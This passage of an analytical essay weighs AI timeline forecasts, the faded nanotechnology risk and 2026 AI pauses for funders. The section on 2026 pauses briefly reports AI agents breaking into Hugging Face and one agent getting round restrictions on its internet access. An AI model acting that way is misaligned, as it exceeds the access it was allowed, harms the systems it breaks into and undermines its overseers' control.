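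|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

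This was an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't state how many answered. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and warned that biases had probably affected the results. For instance, people tend to give a risk more weight when a questionnaire lists it separately, and this one listed nanotechnology twice.

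Even so, the medians give some idea of what a fairly well-informed group believed. The median estimate for extinction by nanotechnology weapons was the same as for extinction by AI, and two and a half times that for extinction by an engineered pandemic. A funder who divided a budget among AI, nanotechnology, engineered pandemics and nuclear war in proportion to these extinction figures would have given about 40% to nanotechnology. That rule would have been crude even in 2008, since it ignores what the money could achieve, but it shows how much a sensible-looking portfolio can depend on the opinions of its time.

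Respondents also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted governments to avoid funding technologies such as nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would get them first. Yudkowsky had recommended roughly the latter eight years earlier.

### Why the worry faded

People concerned with existential risk seem to have discussed nanotechnology much less after about 2010, although no single discovery had settled the matter and hardly anyone explained the change publicly.

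Drexler himself had moved away from the idea of roaming replicators. He came to prefer the term atomically precise manufacturing, by which he meant factories the size of a desktop or larger, where fixed arrays of tiny devices would guide molecules from a supplied feedstock into place. Such a factory could make parts for another factory, but it would not need to move around to find raw materials. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief investigation by the funder now called Coefficient Giving, concluded that somebody would have to design grey-goo machines deliberately, and that it was highly uncertain whether anyone could.

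That weakened the least important part of the original argument. Bostrom had ranked accidents well below deliberate attacks, and Yudkowsky had called nanotechnological war far more likely and far deadlier than grey goo. The kind of factory Drexler described could still produce new weapons quickly and cheaply from a very small industrial base.

Scientists hadn't shown the technology to be impossible either. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, dismissed molecular manufacturing, but Open Philanthropy points out that it devoted only two pages to the subject and seems to have had the earlier assemblers in mind. In a 2006 report, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it thought nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such manufacturing systems. Adam Marblestone, one of its scientific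 advisers, told Open Philanthropy (2014) that molecular manufacturing appeared compatible in principle with the known laws of physics.

The predicted dates for advanced nanotechnology kept moving. In 1995 *Wired* magazine reported Drexler's prediction as 2015. Drexler and his fellow advocate Chris Phoenix later had the shortest timelines of the five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed for its investigation. They thought dangerous or transformative versions might be possible within a decade if investors provided substantial money and researchers agreed on an approach. Neither condition looked close to being met, since Drexler had complained to Beckstead (2014) that misconceptions about the technology were widespread and that research generally focused on shorter-term problems.

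Laboratory progress was slow too. In 1989 IBM researchers moved single atoms with a scanning microscope, which had impressed Yudkowsky. Ben Snodin, who studied the subject at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged in 2022 that the technique hadn't improved much since. He guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way to atomically precise manufacturing in 35 years. The first steps have few commercial uses, so companies have little reason to pay for them.

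Snodin gave a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. He calculated the chance of its arriving after transformative AI separately. He took a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible at all, and a 40% chance that AI would then lead to it before 2040:

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 3%

That made 4–5% in total. He described the numbers as "very made up", and many people would now use a much higher figure than 16%. But even with his numbers, most of the probability came from futures in which AI arrives first, so nanotechnology arriving before AI, as Yudkowsky had feared in 2000, had become the less likely order. On this view, nanotechnology is largely something that advanced AI might bring about.

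A more recent preprint fits Snodin's account, though it is only modest evidence. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a field still in its early stages, whose practical work has gone in a completely different direction from the early visions. Researchers fold DNA into tiny boxes and gears, or arrange atoms on silicon to make very small circuits. Scaling up remains a huge barrier because a large object built from the bottom up has many more places where something can go wrong.

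### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Garfinkel used the nanotechnology forecast as his first example in arguing that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other thoughtful people who have long studied the subject. Yudkowsky had by then said publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In both cases, Garfinkel saw an emerging technology, a prediction of near-term extinction and far more confidence than most experts had. He worried, among other things, that people who overestimate the danger from AI will neglect other existential risks. He called his examples cherry-picked and said that a complete review would be more favorable to Yudkowsky.

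On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he doesn't share. One critic of Garfinkel's post therefore compared it to digging up somebody's high-school essays. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone, found an organisation in response and spend years working for it. He seems right. The disavowal is good evidence of what Yudkowsky believes now, but the failed forecast is still part of his record.

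It matters more whether Yudkowsky learned from the mistake. Garfinkel's impression was that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mostly discussed his failure to see how dangerous AI itself could be, rather than his forecasting. Defenders pointed to a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky brings up his 1999 prediction and says that almost nobody was putting probability distributions on things at the time. This is a weak excuse, because he published a distribution for nanotechnology in the plan he announced on January 1, 2000, though it was far too narrow. He argues more convincingly in the same dialogue that his being wrong at nineteen doesn't prove that nobody else can do better.

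Another commenter argued that all pioneers have mixed records, and that people should give more weight to the general direction a pioneer points in than to the exact probabilities. This is good advice for someone deciding whether AI risk deserves attention at all. A funder dividing a budget between AI and pandemics can't ignore the probabilities so easily, because preventing a pandemic matters only in futures that AI doesn't end. Those are half of all futures if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, but one in ten thousand if it is 99.99%.

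### What the case can teach a funder

Yudkowsky's deadline led him to try to speed up AI, which he now considers the most dangerous technology of all. This did little damage, mainly because the institute never built its AI, and Garfinkel sees little clear use for its early technical work in later AI development. A group with the same beliefs and a billion dollars might have done real harm.

The mistake also had a lucky result. The institute drew Yudkowsky into years of work on AI, during which he came to see how hard it would be to make a superintelligence safe. Garfinkel names him and Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularising concern about misaligned AI. A funder who refused to support anyone with an implausible timeline would have missed this. But mistaken timelines won't reliably produce such benefits, and this one came only after Yudkowsky had changed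 his mind about the plan.

Dropping nanotechnology has done little harm so far. Snodin estimated that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much existential-risk work, had the equivalent of at most half a full-time person thinking about it in the years before 2022, and no disaster followed. Supporters of concentrating on AI can fairly cite this as a case where a community dropped a once-prominent risk without regret. Dropping it did little harm because the dangerous machines didn't exist and probably couldn't appear without warning. The specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed thought sudden dangerous progress was very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, barring a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Snodin therefore wanted only two or three people to spend at least half their time on nanotechnology.

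The nanotechnology case supports reducing work on a speculative technology to monitoring, but it provides little evidence on whether a funder could do the same with pandemic or nuclear work. Nuclear weapons already exist, and a war could start this year. Laboratories, stockpiles and experienced officials may also be much harder to replace than a few nanotechnology analysts.

Yudkowsky's mistaken nanotechnology forecast is also weak evidence about today's AI timelines, because it is a single, memorable failure. In 2000 nobody had demonstrated many of the basic steps that Drexler's factories would need, whereas AI systems already exist. Someone with a five-year median for transformative AI shouldn't move it to fifteen years just because Yudkowsky was wrong about nanotechnology.

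The case is more useful as a check on plans. A funder can ask which of its current decisions it would regret if the expected technology came twenty years late. A funder who asked this in 2000 would have found no reason to oppose a paper study of survival stations, but a strong reason not to rush to build a superintelligence by 2010 without being picky about the result.

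## How much probability to give to late arrival or none

A funder that asks what it would regret if transformative AI came twenty years late also needs to know how likely such a delay is. Based on the record of past forecasts, someone whose median forecast is five years away should give at least a 10% chance to a wait of more than fifteen years. Most forecasts experts published in 2026 imply a higher probability, although new evidence in November moved some of them sharply towards early dates.

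### How to read a timeline distribution

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. In March 2026 Ord reproduced Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely single year but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

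The mode comes before the median because the distribution is skewed right, with a long tail of late dates. AI can't arrive before today, but it can arrive decades later than expected. The skew also makes the mean a poor summary, because a few very late dates move it far into the future. If there is any chance that AI never arrives, the mean doesn't exist.

The late tail is the probability that remains after a given date. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to arrival after January 2037. At least 40% of that 24% was for arrival after 2050.

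Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He gives about a one in five chance of arrival within five years and puts nearly half of the probability after 2040.

Anyone can build such a distribution by fixing the threshold, choosing the dates by which arrival seems 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and drawing a smooth curve through them. It helps to keep the question of whether AI will arrive separate from the question of when. Let *n* be the probability that it never arrives, and let *F*(*t*) be the chance that it arrives by year *t* if it arrives at all. Then

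P(arrival by *t*) = (1 − *n*) × *F*(*t*)

### Dates from a panel and a survey

The Forecasting Research Institute used this two-part form when it asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its demanding definition requires a system that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

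The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. For the experts, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that it arrives after 2050 or never. This is approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may not come from the same people.

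The leftover 20% includes AGI that arrives in 2110, and AGI that arrives in 2060 but costs too much or stays inside a company, so it is not the probability of "never". It also covers a future in which the system exists but the panelists still can't agree on whether it qualifies. A forecast of what a panel will later conclude is harder to interpret than a forecast of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report on the same panel, had to be revised after an error involving a question of this type.

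The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel how AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies' effects on society, a question closer to transformative AI than the one about AGI. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to the level that includes agriculture and 11% to the level above it, which includes the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, compared with about 22% for AGI by then. Some of the gap may come from comparing averages with medians. Some experts may also expect AI to transform society before it meets every part of the AGI definition.

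AI Impacts published a new round of its researcher survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. A year earlier, that date was 2047. But when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the difference. The previous round had the same kind of gap, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts at more than 69 years.

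The survey has other limits. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers are also two years old.

### Ord's argument for a broad distribution

Ord thinks lasting disagreement among experts should lead nearly everyone to adopt a broad distribution. Someone with a narrow one has to assume that well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, but in a dispute between equals, the other person is closer to the truth about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no individual can fully judge. Most of them, including Kokotajlo, have broad distributions themselves.

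The panel data give some support for this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. That result covers all the panel's questions, not only AGI dates, but it suggests that a funder who uses one expert's range leaves out much of the uncertainty.

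The argument is strongest if the experts are equally well informed, and they probably aren't. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. The panel's median expert expected the best system to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from the AI company Anthropic. People who follow such measurements closely deserve more weight, but not all of it. If one expert is three times as likely to be right as another, the less reliable one should still get a quarter of the weight.

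The experts are also forecasting different events. The most quoted long forecast in Ord's essay, a 2045 median from Epoch AI's co-founder Ege Erdil, was for the full automation of remote work. In a small poll by the news site Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of 103 AI researchers thought AGI already existed. Disagreement about what counts as AGI shouldn't make a funder less certain about when a particular event will happen, so some of the spread between experts should disappear once the funder chooses a specific threshold for AGI.

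Defining arrival as the point when AI becomes transformative will often push dates later, since a forecast of what AI can do in a laboratory leaves out the time it takes to change the world. Ord thinks that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, without the experience and trust that senior jobs require, and that acquiring them could take from six months to twenty years depending on the job. This delay matters less to anyone who mainly fears a takeover, because AI that could seize power would end the exposure window without first gaining that experience.

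### Whether the evidence of late 2026 justifies a narrower view

The best case for a narrow distribution rests on a report that METR released on 5 November 2026. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from its own AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm.

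Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. That is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will meet the threshold in Kokotajlo's March forecast before 2028.

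They estimated these dates in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. The agreement is impressive, but the methods rely on a good deal of the same evidence from one company.

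Outsiders can't check the most important part of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted it as commercially sensitive. Readers who largely accept the report also draw different conclusions from it. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when events take longer.

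The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares benchmark results with data on how AI companies use their own systems. He finds that in real work, the systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible tasks. Benchmarks suggest task lengths 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also cites economists who found that higher spending explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

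A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so AI would close it in under two years if task lengths double every four months. Naam's better argument is that OpenAI's internal figures grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. But those figures cover only a few months at one company, so they can't settle the matter either.

The AI Futures Project's own revisions are a further reason for caution. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. When one revision can move a date by several years, a distribution only a year or two wide is hard to defend.

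On Ord's distribution, the chance of arrival after 2040 is about 46%, or odds of 0.85 to 1. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to 30% if the November evidence is twice as likely in worlds where AI comes by 2040 as in the others, and to 18% if it is four times as likely. Getting down to 10% requires evidence nearly eight times as likely in the early worlds. A speed-up like Anthropic's could also happen in a late world, for instance if much of it came from spending, or if automated research later stalled for lack of new ideas. A factor of two to four seems reasonable for an outsider, though somebody who has seen the redacted material might justify a larger one.

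### Blending the forecasts

The table shows the chance of arrival by the end of each year. Figures with an asterisk come from fitting a lognormal curve, as used earlier for a five-year median, to the published points. AI Impacts' new dates are medians, so its curve uses the spread from the 2023 survey.

| Forecast and threshold | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026: top-expert level at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% | 82%* | just under 90% | over 90% |
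| Ord, March 2026: transformative AI | 19%* | 54%* | 66%* | 86%* |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026: panel agrees AGI exists | under 5%* | 22%* | 40% | 80% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024: every task | 21%* | 47%* | 61%* | 85%* |
| AI Impacts, December 2024: every occupation | 4%* | 15%* | 24%* | 51%* |

Kokotajlo's row needs an update for November. In March, he put about 85% on arrival after 2027 and 18% on arrival after 2040, which is roughly a fifth of the 85%. The AI Futures Project now puts 35–65% on arrival after 2027. If the same share of that falls after 2040, the chance of arrival after 2040 drops from 18% to between 7% and 14%. That could be too high if research is speeding up as fast as the group thinks. It could also be too low, because an uneventful 2027 would suggest that the group's models were badly wrong.

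The simplest way to combine forecasts is to multiply each one's probability by a weight and add the results. Ord similarly says that one could do a lot worse than to average the distributions of three well-known forecasters. The next table gives the late tail under four sets of weights. It uses AI Impacts' "every task" answers and takes the November version of Kokotajlo's forecast to be 10% after 2040 and 6% after 2050.

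| Weights: Kokotajlo / Ord / panel / AI Impacts | After 2040 or never, with Kokotajlo's March forecast | After 2040 or never, with the November version | After 2050 or never, with the November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 20 / 50 / 20 | 61% | 60% | 45% |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 49% | 47% | 35% |
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 30% | 25% | 18% |
| 90 / the rest shared equally | 22% | 15% | 10% |

With equal weights, the large November revision lowers the late tail by only two percentage points. The choice of weights matters far more. Even a funder who gives 70% of the weight to the shortest timelines still has a 25% chance of arrival after 2040, because the other forecasts have long tails. To get below 15%, the funder would have to give the other three forecasts a combined weight of less than 10%.

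Ord's distribution already reflects other experts' views, so including it counts some opinions twice, but dropping it hardly changes the equal-weight result of 47%. Replacing the panel's AGI dates with the 35% chance it gave to an effect at least as large as agriculture's lowers that result to about 44%. Using the "every occupation" answers instead of the "every task" answers raises it to 55%.

Equal weights are too generous to the slow forecasts because the survey answers are two years old and the panel underestimated progress on METR's tasks. A 90% weight on the AI Futures Project's forecast is hard to defend while outsiders can't examine its main evidence. For an outside funder, weights between these imply a 20–40% chance that transformative AI comes after 2040 or never. Since 2040 is 14 years away, this is close to the probability of late arrival or none.

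### How likely "never" is

Hardly any of these forecasts give a probability that AGI will never arrive. In the Cybernews poll, according to Playtech, four of the researchers (3.9%) thought that AGI cannot be built. A researcher who saw a 10% chance that AGI will never arrive would not have chosen that answer, so the poll doesn't show that researchers give this outcome a 4% chance on average.

Late arrival or none deserves more than a token probability partly because the present approach may stop producing gains. Ord points out that some of the growth in computing power came from companies spending more and diverting existing chips to AI, which can't continue indefinitely. AI has also made its largest recent gains in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but most work can't be checked this way. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental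 breakthrough. The usual reply is that human brains prove general intelligence is physically possible, and that researchers would have centuries to find another approach. I think this reply is mostly right, so these obstacles are good evidence that AGI will arrive late but only weak evidence that it never will.

AI might also keep improving without ever transforming civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave the most probability for 2040, 35% on average, to AI having an impact comparable to electricity, which changed daily life enormously but ranks below agriculture on their scale. This is a serious possibility for 2040 but less convincing as a permanent limit, since a system that cheaply outperformed professionals in every office job would probably speed up research as well.

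Models can leave out whole categories of obstacle, a limitation noted in *AI 2027*'s successors. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported a model's estimate of a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of its authors, thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Unknown obstacles are a reason to give late arrival more probability, though few would last for ever. The update's forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out deliberate halts, and a funder has to add the probability of those separately.

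A nuclear war or pandemic could prevent transformative AI by destroying the societies that would build it. A funder should leave this possibility out of *n*, because the exposure-window formula already counts such disasters.

The long tails of existing forecasts put rough limits on the probability of no arrival. Ord gives 10% to arrival more than a century away or never. A reader of his essay noted that the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence as 2027 to 2195, so even a leading advocate of short timelines leaves about 10% beyond 2195. Superintelligence is a higher threshold, though, and that interval predates the November revision. A probability of 3–10% for no arrival, before adding the chance of deliberate halts, seems defensible, with 5% as a working figure.

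The probability that transformative AI will never arrive should rise the longer it fails to appear. Suppose a funder adopts Ord's distribution and assigns 5 percentage points of its tail to the possibility that it will never arrive. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2050, only 34% of the original probability remains, so the probability that it never will rises to 5/34, or about 15%.

For most grants, the exact split of probability between "after 2100" and "never" matters little, because a project that reduces pandemic risk for thirty years does the same good in either case. The split matters more for work with lasting effects, such as a durable arms-control treaty. If the yearly risk of nuclear conflict stays at 0.5%, the chance of at least one conflict is 39% over one century and 78% over three.

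## If AI is paused, banned or stalls

Because many AI timelines leave out deliberate halts, a funder has to judge separately whether something will stop AI development, how long the delay would last and how dangerous the world would be in the meantime. That danger depends on the cause of the delay as well as its length. A treaty or a war between the United States and China could delay AI by ten years, but probably only the treaty would make nuclear war less likely.

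### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026, at first after losing control of their own systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would stop training its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

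The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Leaders at OpenAI and Google also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). President Trump refused, calling the warnings exaggerated and blaming "negative forces" for them (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He repeated the refusal at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, telling other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports the word as "robust" instead of "globalist", which would make the refusal broader.

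*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No incident prompted this latest delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

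These measures delay dangerous AI by less than their length suggests. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for such research. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, even if the law started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

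So these pauses are not evidence that AI will stop for decades. A company that pauses for six weeks to improve its security intends to resume, and Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping AI development was "infeasible and undesirable". Investors don't seem to have expected a stop either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The pauses do show that companies will give something up for safety, which makes a negotiated slowdown a little more plausible than it looked a year earlier.

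### What could hold AI up for longer

An international ban could last longest, but the governments that would have to agree to one have hardly begun working towards it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an understanding the two presidents reached in Shenzhen about the military use of AI. Earlier in the year they had agreed to communicate better about AI risks and to extend a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. None of these agreements limits which AI models either country may train. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

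Arms-control treaties can last for decades without stopping everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards. An AI ban would need much better inspection. If the two governments managed that, they would probably be on good enough terms to lower the risk of nuclear war too, and their inspectors would gain experience that might help with biological inspections. But a ban could start a conflict if one side caught the other cheating and threatened its data centres.

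Congress could halt AI development in the United States without waiting for China. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also suspend training of any system using at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Cappelletti (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Democrats won both chambers in November (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). Trump could still veto it until his term ends in January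 2029.

A purely American halt might not delay transformative AI by much. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American pause longer than that would mostly change which country developed it first, unless China also slowed down. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill calls for international agreements. Without them, a domestic halt would change the length of the exposure window by months and leave pandemic and nuclear risk roughly unchanged.

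Technical limits could delay AI for anything from a few years to most of a century, because nobody can predict when researchers will find the missing idea. Such a stall needs no enforcement and gives governments no reason to co-operate. Biological research would continue, and people would keep using existing AI systems. Ordinary work on pandemics and nuclear war most clearly becomes more valuable in this case, because the yearly risks stay much the same and continue for many more years.

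Shortages of chips, electricity or money would probably last for years, not decades, because companies can build power stations and high prices attract new suppliers. Resistance to data centres is growing. By Landes's account, American communities passed about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on them in November, mostly because of utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. But if one town rejects a data centre, the developer may just build it in the next county. Money was hardly short at the end of 2026, when Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record. If investors did lose faith, funders whose wealth was in AI companies would have less to give just when other risks deserved a larger share.

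A war over Taiwan would be one of the worst ways to delay AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and replacing its factories would take several years. In Shenzhen, Xi urged Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). A war would slow AI, but it would also bring two nuclear powers into direct conflict and give each government a strong reason to put its remaining chips into a military AI project with few outside checks. A full nuclear war or a terrible pandemic might stop AI for decades, but most of the harm that a funder wanted to prevent would already have happened, so a hedge against that kind of delay has to work before the catastrophe.

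A smaller disaster might lead to a ban. Garekar thinks major legislation or global co-operation is unlikely before serious incidents occur, which implies that a bad enough incident could change the politics quickly.

A deliberate halt would delay transformative AI past 2040 only if it bound at least the United States and China, began before AI was already transformative, and lasted a decade or more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the two countries agree to a binding halt in time, and a 25% chance that such a halt then lasts long enough. The chance of both is 5%, which seems generous given the situation in December 2026. If a funder put the chance of late arrival at 30% before considering a halt, the 5% applies to the other 70% and adds 3.5 percentage points. A funder using a forecast such as Ord's, which may already allow for political delays, should add less.

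A five-year stop in AI progress is more likely than a fifteen-year one. For a person who expects transformative AI in five years, even the shorter stop doubles the time in which a nuclear war or pandemic can happen before it arrives.

### Which risks lead while AI is on hold

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks, also called transition risks. A pause adds to a state risk, such as nuclear war, in proportion to its length. It only postpones a step risk, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

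A pause may therefore make the transition to AI safer, but it also prolongs exposure to other existential risks. Stephen McAleese's paper *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives the estimates from Ord's *The Precipice* needed to compare these effects. The yearly figures below spread each estimate evenly over the century.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Chance this century | Average per year |
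|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.105% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |

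If AI development is suspended, engineered pandemics become the largest named risk, about 33 times as large as nuclear war. Unforeseen risks are as large as engineered pandemics, but it is hard to fund work against risks nobody has identified. Together, the risks other than AI come to about 0.09% a year.

In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he described some changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it. He didn't give a new table of estimates. Even if nuclear risk had tripled, his original estimate for engineered pandemics would still be about eleven times as large.

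Ord's estimates are one philosopher's judgements, and they don't describe a century without AI. They include the chance that superintelligence arrives and ends the other dangers, so a long pause should raise his pandemic figure. But a pause might also keep AI from speeding up the biology that a pathogen designer would need, which should lower it. The averages also don't show how the risk changes over time. The danger from a new biological technique may be close to zero for thirty years and then jump when a small group can use it.

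Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war understates its importance during a pause, because it counts only the existential catastrophe that war itself might cause. McAleese points out that a great-power war could raise other existential risks by making co-operation harder. A nuclear crisis could end a negotiated ban on AI even if hardly anyone died, so someone who depends on the ban for safety has an additional reason to fund nuclear diplomacy.

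### The AI risk that remains

AI would still pose some risk during a pause. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, nobody could train or modify the systems it covers, and companies couldn't deploy unreleased ones. People could apparently keep using models that companies had already released, including to carry out cyberattacks or help make a biological weapon. No government could recall model weights that developers had already published.

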